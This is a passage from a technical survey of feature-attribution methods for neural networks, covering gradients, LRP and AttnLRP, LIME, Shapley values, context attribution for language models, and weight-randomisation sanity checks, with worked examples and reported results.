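Here M is the gradient map, and each eₖ is a separate draw of normal noise with standard deviation σ. For max(a, b) with b = 1, the sensitivities to a and b swap abruptly when a falls from 1.01 to 0.99. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 gives about 0.53 for a and 0.47 for b before the fall, and the reverse after it, so the map barely changes. With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the average score over all the noisy copies, which is a different function from the original score. Whether it is faithful depends on which of the two the user wants to know about.

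Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, judging both by eye. They also inspected 200 images and found that SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, but this is evidence only of plausibility. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, noise with σ = 0.2 almost never brings x below 1, where the gradient is non-zero, so the average gradient stays close to 0. Users can combine SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients by averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies.

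### Guided backpropagation

Changing the backward pass can also produce cleaner maps. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted to visualise units in a network without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional visualisation failed on this network because it relies on a record of where those largest values were. Springenberg and colleagues replaced it with guided backpropagation, which differs from the ordinary gradient only at the ReLUs.

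*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the three rules side by side. The ordinary gradient blocks the backward signal if the ReLU's input z was negative, whereas the deconvolutional method blocks it if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case:

| Input z to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
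|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal means that the ReLU's output lowers the score or unit under study. In guided backpropagation, Springenberg and colleagues dropped these signals to show only what activates the unit, which made the pictures much sharper. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) objects that the method can then miss evidence against a class. Suppose a network computes 3a − 2b for positive inputs as ReLU(3a) − ReLU(2b). The signal that reaches the second ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives b an importance of 0, even though b lowers the output by 8 when b = 4.

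Guided backpropagation still suffers from saturation, because it blocks every signal that the ordinary gradient blocks. The sharpness of its maps is also misleading, as later experiments found that the maps depend little on the weights in a network's upper layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) had already seen a sign of this in *Grad-CAM*, where guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for a photograph of a cat and a dog whether they asked about the cat or the dog.

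### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Grad-CAM, produces maps that separate the cat from the dog by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Filters in this layer respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and their responses still preserve position. Each filter k produces a grid of responses Aᵏ, with one response for each region of the photograph. Grad-CAM proceeds in three steps.

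1. Compute the derivative of the class score S with respect to every response in the grid.
2. Average the derivatives over the Z positions in each grid, which gives one weight per filter: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the grids using these weights, and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

For example, suppose one filter responds to cat ears with a strength of 4 in the top left of the photograph, and another responds to dog snouts with a strength of 5 in the bottom right. If their weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.2, the totals are 2 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero to show only the regions that support the class, so the final map highlights only the top left. Grad-CAM therefore shares this limitation with guided backpropagation.

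The map is coarse. In the networks they used, it is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. To recover detail, they enlarged the map and multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The result shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog, but its fine detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation and is no more trustworthy than that method.

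Averaging the derivatives also loses information. If a filter's response raises the score in one half of the photograph and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the filter gets zero weight and disappears from the map. On ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues' boxes had a localisation error of 56.5% with one guess per image, compared with 61.1% for boxes from plain gradients on the same network. As with the 2013 saliency maps, finding objects successfully doesn't show that the network relied on them.

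### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, divides up the score itself instead of following its derivatives. It calls the amount that each unit receives its relevance. The class score starts with a relevance equal to its own value, and every unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the most common version, the ε-rule, unit i in one layer receives from the units j above it

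Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

Here xᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j, including its constant term (the bias). The small number ε prevents division by zero.

The earlier network, which computes 3a − 2b by adding the hidden units a − b and 2a − b, outputs −5 at a = 1 and b = 4. The hidden units receive relevances equal to their values, −3 and −2. In the first unit, a contributed 1 and b −4, and in the second, a contributed 2 and b −4. Adding each input's contributions gives a relevance of 3 for a and −8 for b. The relevances in each layer add up to the output, −5, a property called conservation.

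Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the derivative of each nonlinear function g is replaced with the ratio g(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the derivative. If ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions in a network and ε is negligible, the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input. The sigmoid function outputs about 0.5 when z is near zero, so the ratio there is much larger than the derivative. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in this case because it assigned almost all the importance to a few features.

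The ε-rule therefore doesn't avoid saturation in a ReLU network. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance of 1 goes to the constant term and x gets nothing. DeepLIFT, a related method, avoids saturation by comparing each unit's value with its value at a baseline. It replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function with the average slope between the two values, and in this example it gives x an attribution of 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients and approximates it well, except in networks that multiply features together.

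Sundararajan and colleagues objected that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. They gave two networks that compute the same function:

- **Network A**: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- **Network B**: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both output 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 when both inputs are 0. Working through the rules gives these attributions for x₁ and x₂:

| Method | Network A | Network B | Sum |
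|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP, constants receive no relevance | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP, constants receive relevance (ε-rule) | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |

The objection therefore depends on how LRP treats constant terms. If they receive no relevance, the attributions add up to the output but differ between the networks. If they receive relevance, LRP matches gradient times input and gives both networks the same attributions, but these add up to 2 because the constant is assigned −1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection to LRP without making this distinction.

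### What transformers changed

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain operations that these rules were not designed for. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector of numbers. In each attention layer, a token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors, called values, that are computed from the tokens. The weights are also computed from the tokens, using a softmax, so the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

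Gradient times input counts the product of an attention weight and a value twice. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, and the method assigns 2 to each. Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, and the contributions from gradient times input add up to almost zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. It proposed an LRP variant that treats both the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants. In the example, this variant assigns 2 to the value and 0 to the weight.

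However, the explanation leaves out how the network computed the attention weights. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept the constant divisor but propagated relevance through the weights. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally, so the weight and the value in the example get 1 each. At the softmax it applies gradient times input, which breaks conservation. They justified this by pointing out that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each, as if it contained a constant term that should receive some of the relevance.

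They tested the methods by replacing parts of the input, once in order from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two resulting output curves, and higher is better. These are some of the results for an image transformer (ViT-B-16) and for the language model LLaMa 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles:

| Method | Image transformer | Language model |
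|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| The same, with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first on both the image transformer and the language model. On the image transformer, nearly all of its advantage over the 2022 variant came from the γ-rule, an older LRP rule that reduces noise by giving more weight to positive contributions. The new treatment of attention added only 0.13. On the language model, which doesn't need the γ-rule, the new treatment accounted for the whole gain. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledged that such tests can create off-distribution inputs.

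LRP also assigns relevance to hidden units. Achtibat and colleagues applied a version of it, AttnLRP, to Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a unit in layer 17 that responds to text about cold places as relevant. When they switched that unit off and strongly activated one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the units can steer the output, but it is weaker evidence that the first unit produced "Arctic", because they changed both units at once.

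### Successors to AttnLRP

Arras and colleagues showed in 2025 that AttnLRP is gradient times input with a modified gradient. To split a product equally, a programmer writes it as the sum of two halves and marks one half as a constant for the backward pass. This halves the gradient without changing the output. The new implementation was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

They also tested it on grammar. In about 29,000 natural sentences, a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and each method had to explain the difference between the two scores. The researchers counted how often the subject of the verb was among the two most relevant tokens:

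| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 24% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 37% | 26% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% |
| AttnLRP | 88% | 71% |
| ALTI-Logit | 69% | 87% |

ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the score, did better than AttnLRP on GPT2-small but worse on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two models have mostly similar components. The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb does so by using the subject. This is generally likely, but a model could sometimes rely on another word that happens to match the subject in grammatical number.

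Other successors extend the rules to more of the network or to more kinds of network. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier rules for transformers violate conservation because they assign no relevance to positional encoding, the part of the network that represents word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which applies rules to the individual operations that the software records during a prediction, so it isn't limited to one architecture.

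Work in 2026 has mostly applied AttnLRP to new problems. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules to score tokens in models that process images and text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the size of the attributions over many inputs to a forecasting model to turn local explanations into a global one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies language models' mistakes by explaining the difference between the scores of two tokens. It traces relevance through the hidden vectors of every layer and assembles the results into a graph. The paper judges AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives and uses it for that reason, even though AttnLRP relaxes conservation, the property that *Revisiting LRP* set out to restore.

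## How do methods that remove features assign importance?

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can be zero for a very important feature. Removal methods make large changes instead. They take out part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 such methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain, and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

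### Occlusion

The simplest removal method is occlusion, the technique behind Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. The importance of a patch p is the fall in the output when something covers it:

A(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Zeiler and Fergus used the probability of the correct class as the output f. To find out whether their network was recognising the object in a photograph or only its surroundings, they moved the square across the photograph and mapped the probability at each position. For a Pomeranian photographed with a tennis ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable label, which was "pomeranian" for most positions but "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

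Occlusion avoids the saturation problem for a single feature. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, replacing 2 with 0 gives x an importance of 1. But it fails when two features supply the same evidence. In the film review where either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for an output of 1 ("negative"), each word gets an importance of 0, although deleting both changes the output. In a photograph, the result would therefore depend on whether the square is large enough to cover both pieces of evidence.

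### LIME

One remedy is to remove many different combinations of features and summarise the results. LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does this with a surrogate model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels known as super-pixels.
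2. Create altered inputs by keeping a random selection of the parts. For images, LIME greys out the other super-pixels.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each altered input a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which parts are present. The method first selects K parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those K parts by least squares.

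The coefficients are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it still has. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, and in this version it allows at most K non-zero coefficients.

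Ribeiro and colleagues required only local faithfulness, because an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. They noted that local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness, because a feature that matters for one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. A globally faithful explanation would also be locally faithful, but finding one that people can understand is hard for a complex model.

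"Why Should I Trust You?" applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. For one post, LIME's most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier could use the word to predict the class.

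A list of super-pixels cannot explain some behaviours. For example, it cannot show that a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour belongs to the whole image. A linear surrogate can also fit badly if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit on the altered inputs and reporting it to the user.

The film review shows what a poor fit looks like. Let a and b be 1 if "dreadful" and "awful" are present and 0 if not. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is

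g = ¼ + ½a + ½b

Each word gets ½, which is more informative than the zeros from occlusion. But the surrogate predicts 1.25 for the actual review, while the classifier outputs 1. It is also off by 0.25 for each of the other three combinations.

LIME would give less weight to combinations with more words missing. Suppose each missing word divides the weight by four. The best fit is then 0.64 + 0.2a + 0.2b, which predicts 1.04 for the actual review and 0.64, instead of 0, for a review with neither word. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficients approach 0, the value occlusion gives. The importance of "dreadful" can therefore be anywhere between 0 and ½, depending on a setting that Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement.

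### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. To apply them to a prediction, we start with no features and add one at a time until the input is complete. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when we add it. Since the credit depends on the order, a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

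The review's two words can be added in two orders. If "dreadful" comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and "awful" adds nothing. If "awful" comes first, the reverse happens. Each word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, ½.

Many orders can share the same step, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features already present:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

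Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a version for machine learning called SHAP. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

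- **Local accuracy**: the constant and the numbers add up to the model's output for the input. This is completeness in another form.
- **Missingness**: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its number doesn't fall.

The theorem holds for a given definition of v(S), so it doesn't settle how to remove a feature.

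Exact calculation requires the output for every set of features, and 20 features already have more than a million sets. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates the values by regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate to the outputs for altered inputs, but it weights an input with s of its M features present by

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all the sets with these weights gives the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP fits a sample of the sets. They also showed that LIME's own weights do not recover Shapley values in general, so LIME can violate local accuracy or consistency. The prediction of 1.25 for the review is a violation of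 local accuracy.

The weights are largest for sets that are nearly complete or nearly empty. With 15 features, a set of one or fourteen has a weight of 0.067, while a set of seven has a weight of 0.00004. KernelSHAP is therefore not local in Ribeiro and colleagues' sense, because it weights an input with almost everything missing as heavily as one with almost everything intact.

Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose a different classifier calls a review negative only if it contains both words. In each order, the word that arrives last now gets all the credit, and the average is again ½. The table compares the two classifiers on the review with both words:

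| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0 each | 1 each |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | ½ each, constant ¼ | ½ each, constant −¼ |
| Linear surrogate, weight divided by 4 per missing word | 0.2 each, constant 0.64 | 0.8 each, constant −0.64 |
| Shapley values | ½ each | ½ each |

Deleting one word at a time distinguishes the two classifiers, while their Shapley values are identical. But the scores from single deletions add up to 0 for one classifier and 2 for the other, although both classifiers output 1.

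A feature's effects in different orders can also cancel out. If a classifier outputs 1 only when exactly one of the two words is present, each word raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second. Both Shapley values are 0, yet deleting either word changes the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions and inputs, a feature relevant to the prediction has a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. The paper uses a definition of relevance from logic, based on which features are needed to guarantee the prediction, so the proof partly reflects a disagreement about what importance means.

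### Random and learned masks

RISE, a method for images, hides random regions many times and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. If it were applied to the words of the review, and each word had an even chance of being kept, each decisive word would score 1. An irrelevant word would still score ¾, because at least one decisive word is usually kept too, so only the differences between scores are informative.

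Other methods search for a mask instead of drawing masks at random. Meaningful Perturbations looks for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the class score. In the review example, the smallest such region is both words. A search for the smallest region that is enough by itself to keep the score high would return only one of the words, chosen arbitrarily.

### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

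All these methods have to put another value in place of a removed feature, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a model decides on loans using an applicant's income and the value of their home, and we want to remove the home value of someone who earns $20,000. Sarpong and Commey give formulas for three options, where x_S stands for the features that remain:

| Definition of absence | Output v(S) | Replacement for the home value |
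|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | f(x_S, x′) | A set figure, such as 0 or the average |
| Independent draws | E[f(x_S, X)] | The home values of all applicants, averaging the outputs |
| Conditional draws | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | The home values of applicants who also earn $20,000, averaging the outputs |

Independent and conditional draws give the same results only if the features are statistically independent, which income and home value are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, but because these are hard to compute, they assumed the features were independent and used independent draws as an approximation.

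Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In their example, the data have two columns, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂ entirely. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the outputs are:

| Features present | Conditional draws | Independent draws |
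|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional draws, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so adding x₂ first raises the output from ½ to 1. Adding it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼, and x₁ also gets ¼. Conditional draws therefore give x₂ half of the total attribution, even though the model never uses it. With independent draws, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0.

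Janzing and colleagues explained why this is consistent with the guarantee that Shapley values give 0 to a player who contributes nothing. The guarantee applies to the function v, not to the model f, and v does depend on x₂ when the draws are conditional.

The general argument for independent draws is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world. To measure one input's effect, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, which corresponds to drawing them independently of the value we set. If we only observed that value, it would also change what we expect the other inputs to be.

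Janzing and colleagues also tested both options on linear models, including models that used three randomly chosen columns of smartphone sensor data to predict a fourth. They took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct answer, and independent draws came closer to it. Lundberg and Lee had already shown that, for a linear model, this product is the Shapley value under independent draws, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but gives no separate reason to prefer one definition.

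Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, called the choice between conditional and independent draws a catch-22. They noted that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't read can be desirable. For example, a lender's model might not read applicants' race but might use a proxy for it, such as where they live. Conditional draws can reveal this indirect influence, while independent draws always give race a value of 0.

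Conditional draws, however, make the attribution depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose either of two rare, unrelated words, A and B, is enough to make the model output 1, so each has a Shapley value of about ½. Add a column C that always equals B and that the model ignores. C gives the same information as B, so the three columns get about ⅓ each. A's value falls although the model computes the same function. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that if B is a sensitive characteristic and C a seemingly harmless column that matches it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers.

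Independent draws avoid this but can create off-distribution inputs. If a dataset contains the length, width and area of rooms, replacing the area independently produces rooms whose area isn't their length times their width.

Other definitions use knowledge about the world. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, average only over certain orders, for example those in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all orders and instead simulates how setting one feature would change the others.

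The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the question is which inputs enter the calculation, Janzing and colleagues' example shows that conditional draws give the wrong answer. But an auditor may want to know whether decisions track race through other variables, and can't learn this from the value of 0 that independent draws assign to race when the model doesn't take it as an input. Both kinds of result are called "SHAP values". According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP computes values with independent draws, while the original algorithm for decision trees, TreeSHAP, estimated conditional ones.

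### Attribution to passages in a prompt

When a language model is given documents along with a question, removal methods can help find which passages led to a statement in its answer. This is called context attribution, because the documents are the model's context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause a model to make a statement from passages that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the misread sentence caused the claim, but no passage supports it.

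ContextCite adapts the surrogate approach. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the context and computes the probability that the model would still produce the original answer. It repeats this many times, converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso. Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, the fit needs few repetitions. One example used 32 repetitions for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

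Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't give more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Every selection of sentences is equally likely, so a typical selection leaves out about half the context. Each coefficient therefore describes a sentence's average effect in documents with many sentences removed, which may differ from its effect in the full document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell when they deleted the highest-ranked sentences, and how well the attributions ranked random deletions by their effect. With 32 repetitions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried, including gradients and average attention weights. Both tests delete sentences, as ContextCite does, so they show only that it predicts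 the effects of deletions well.

The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the context. When these instructions changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had caused the change.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the deletion of one passage at a time, for example by running a smaller model in place of the original. AT2, introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), uses the attention weights that a model already computes. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and only some of these are good indicators of what influences the answer. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head from deletions on a set of training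 examples. It can then attribute a new answer without further deletions, and it performed about as well as methods that need many. The researchers also applied it to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering, to find which steps influenced the conclusion.

The amount of computation matters most for AI agents, whose conversations can be long. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through several turns of such conversations and reports that each use of ContextCite in this setting took 64 runs of the model, compared with one for attention-based methods.

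*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effect of deleting each individual token, with guaranteed accuracy. Instead of deleting tokens, the method gives each one a suppression level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed), which acts through the attention layers. One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to all the levels at once. Further passes in random directions estimate the curvature and higher-order terms, which a plain gradient misses. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows roughly as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and tests on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this assumption.

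### Combinations of passages

A linear surrogate can't represent interactions between words or passages. For the review in which either word is enough, the exact formula is a + b − ab, where −ab is the interaction term. If the four combinations of words are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate accounts for only two-thirds of the variation in the classifier's output. Predictions made by adding up the Shapley values of the words present account for one-third.

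*SPEX* (2025) chooses which parts of the input to hide according to a mathematical design, so it can recover a few large interactions without trying every combination. It still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It builds on the observation that when a group of features has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one prediction, are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs and extracts the most important interactions from the trees.

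On film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate. The linear surrogate stopped improving as Butler and colleagues added more masked inputs, which suggests that it did worse because it leaves out interactions. ContextCite's good results are compatible with this finding, since one of its main tests checked only the order of the predictions. In the review example, the surrogate's predictions of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 are all wrong, but the lowest correctly goes to the review with neither word.

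### Evidence that the model has twice

Documents often state the same fact more than once, so the either-word problem is common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in long visual documents and found that 59 appeared in more than one place, usually on different pages. If a test masks only one copy, the model can still get the answer from another. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by dropping questions without a single clear source. One such procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated, so a benchmark built this way will contain too few of these harder cases.

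Deleting one passage at a time gives every copy of a repeated fact an importance of 0. The guarantee from Liaw and colleagues doesn't change this, because it concerns how accurately they estimate the effects of those deletions. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values to decide which passages to keep and describes a case in which single deletions fail because of redundancy. Shapley values divide the credit equally among the copies, so five copies get ⅕ each. An equally weighted linear surrogate gives each only 1/16, because a copy matters only when the other four are all missing. The Lasso may then reduce that coefficient to zero. But exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that they are feasible only for small numbers of documents.

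Sometimes the second copy is in the model itself. A document in the prompt may state a fact that the model already learned in training, and editing the prompt can't remove that knowledge. Deleting the document then changes the output little, and even its Shapley value is near zero.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what three language models knew by training them further on a set of cybersecurity documents, and compared attributions before and after. The context for each question combined passages from those documents with passages that the model hadn't seen. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods. On a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks, where 1 means identical rankings, the rankings before and after training agreed by only 0.34 to 0.56. The attributions became smaller for the three methods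 based on the probability of the answer. Trinh and colleagues also tried to infer from the attributions whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights, but they were right at most 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

They concluded that the methods are unfaithful when the context overlaps with the model's knowledge, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its importance. That conclusion depends on their definition, which credits a passage for the knowledge it carries rather than for the effect of its text. The extra training may also have changed which passages the models relied on, in which case a faithful ranking should change too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had treated the same behaviour as an advantage of ContextCite. They wrote that if a model answers from what it learned in training, the method should attribute the statement to no part of the context.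 A low score is correct on that view, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the passage was irrelevant or the model already knew what it said.

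## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Training stores what a network learns in its weights, which start out random. If a saliency map explains what the network has learned, replacing the trained weights with random numbers should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the training labels.

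### Randomising the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues first replaced the weights at the top of the network, where it computes the class scores, with small random numbers. They computed a new map for the same photograph, then randomised the next block of layers down as well. They continued this "cascading randomisation" for 17 steps, until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

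They compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The same correlation after dropping the minus signs, so that strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it both rank high.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps by their averages, their variation and how closely they vary together.
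- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each map.

To check that high values reflected real similarity, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four similarity measures were within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, showed no change even when the whole network was random. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because on Inception v3 its SSIM scores clustered at the top of the range with those of the two methods that failed.

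Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with random weights, so a radiologist who found the first map convincing would have found the second equally so.

Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The X-ray comparison also randomised the early layers, so it may have the same fault. But in Sixt and colleagues' experiments, the guided backpropagation map stayed identical even when they randomised the last layer. The method therefore still fails the test, because the last layer decides which class gets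 the highest score.

### Maps that keep the outline and lose the signs

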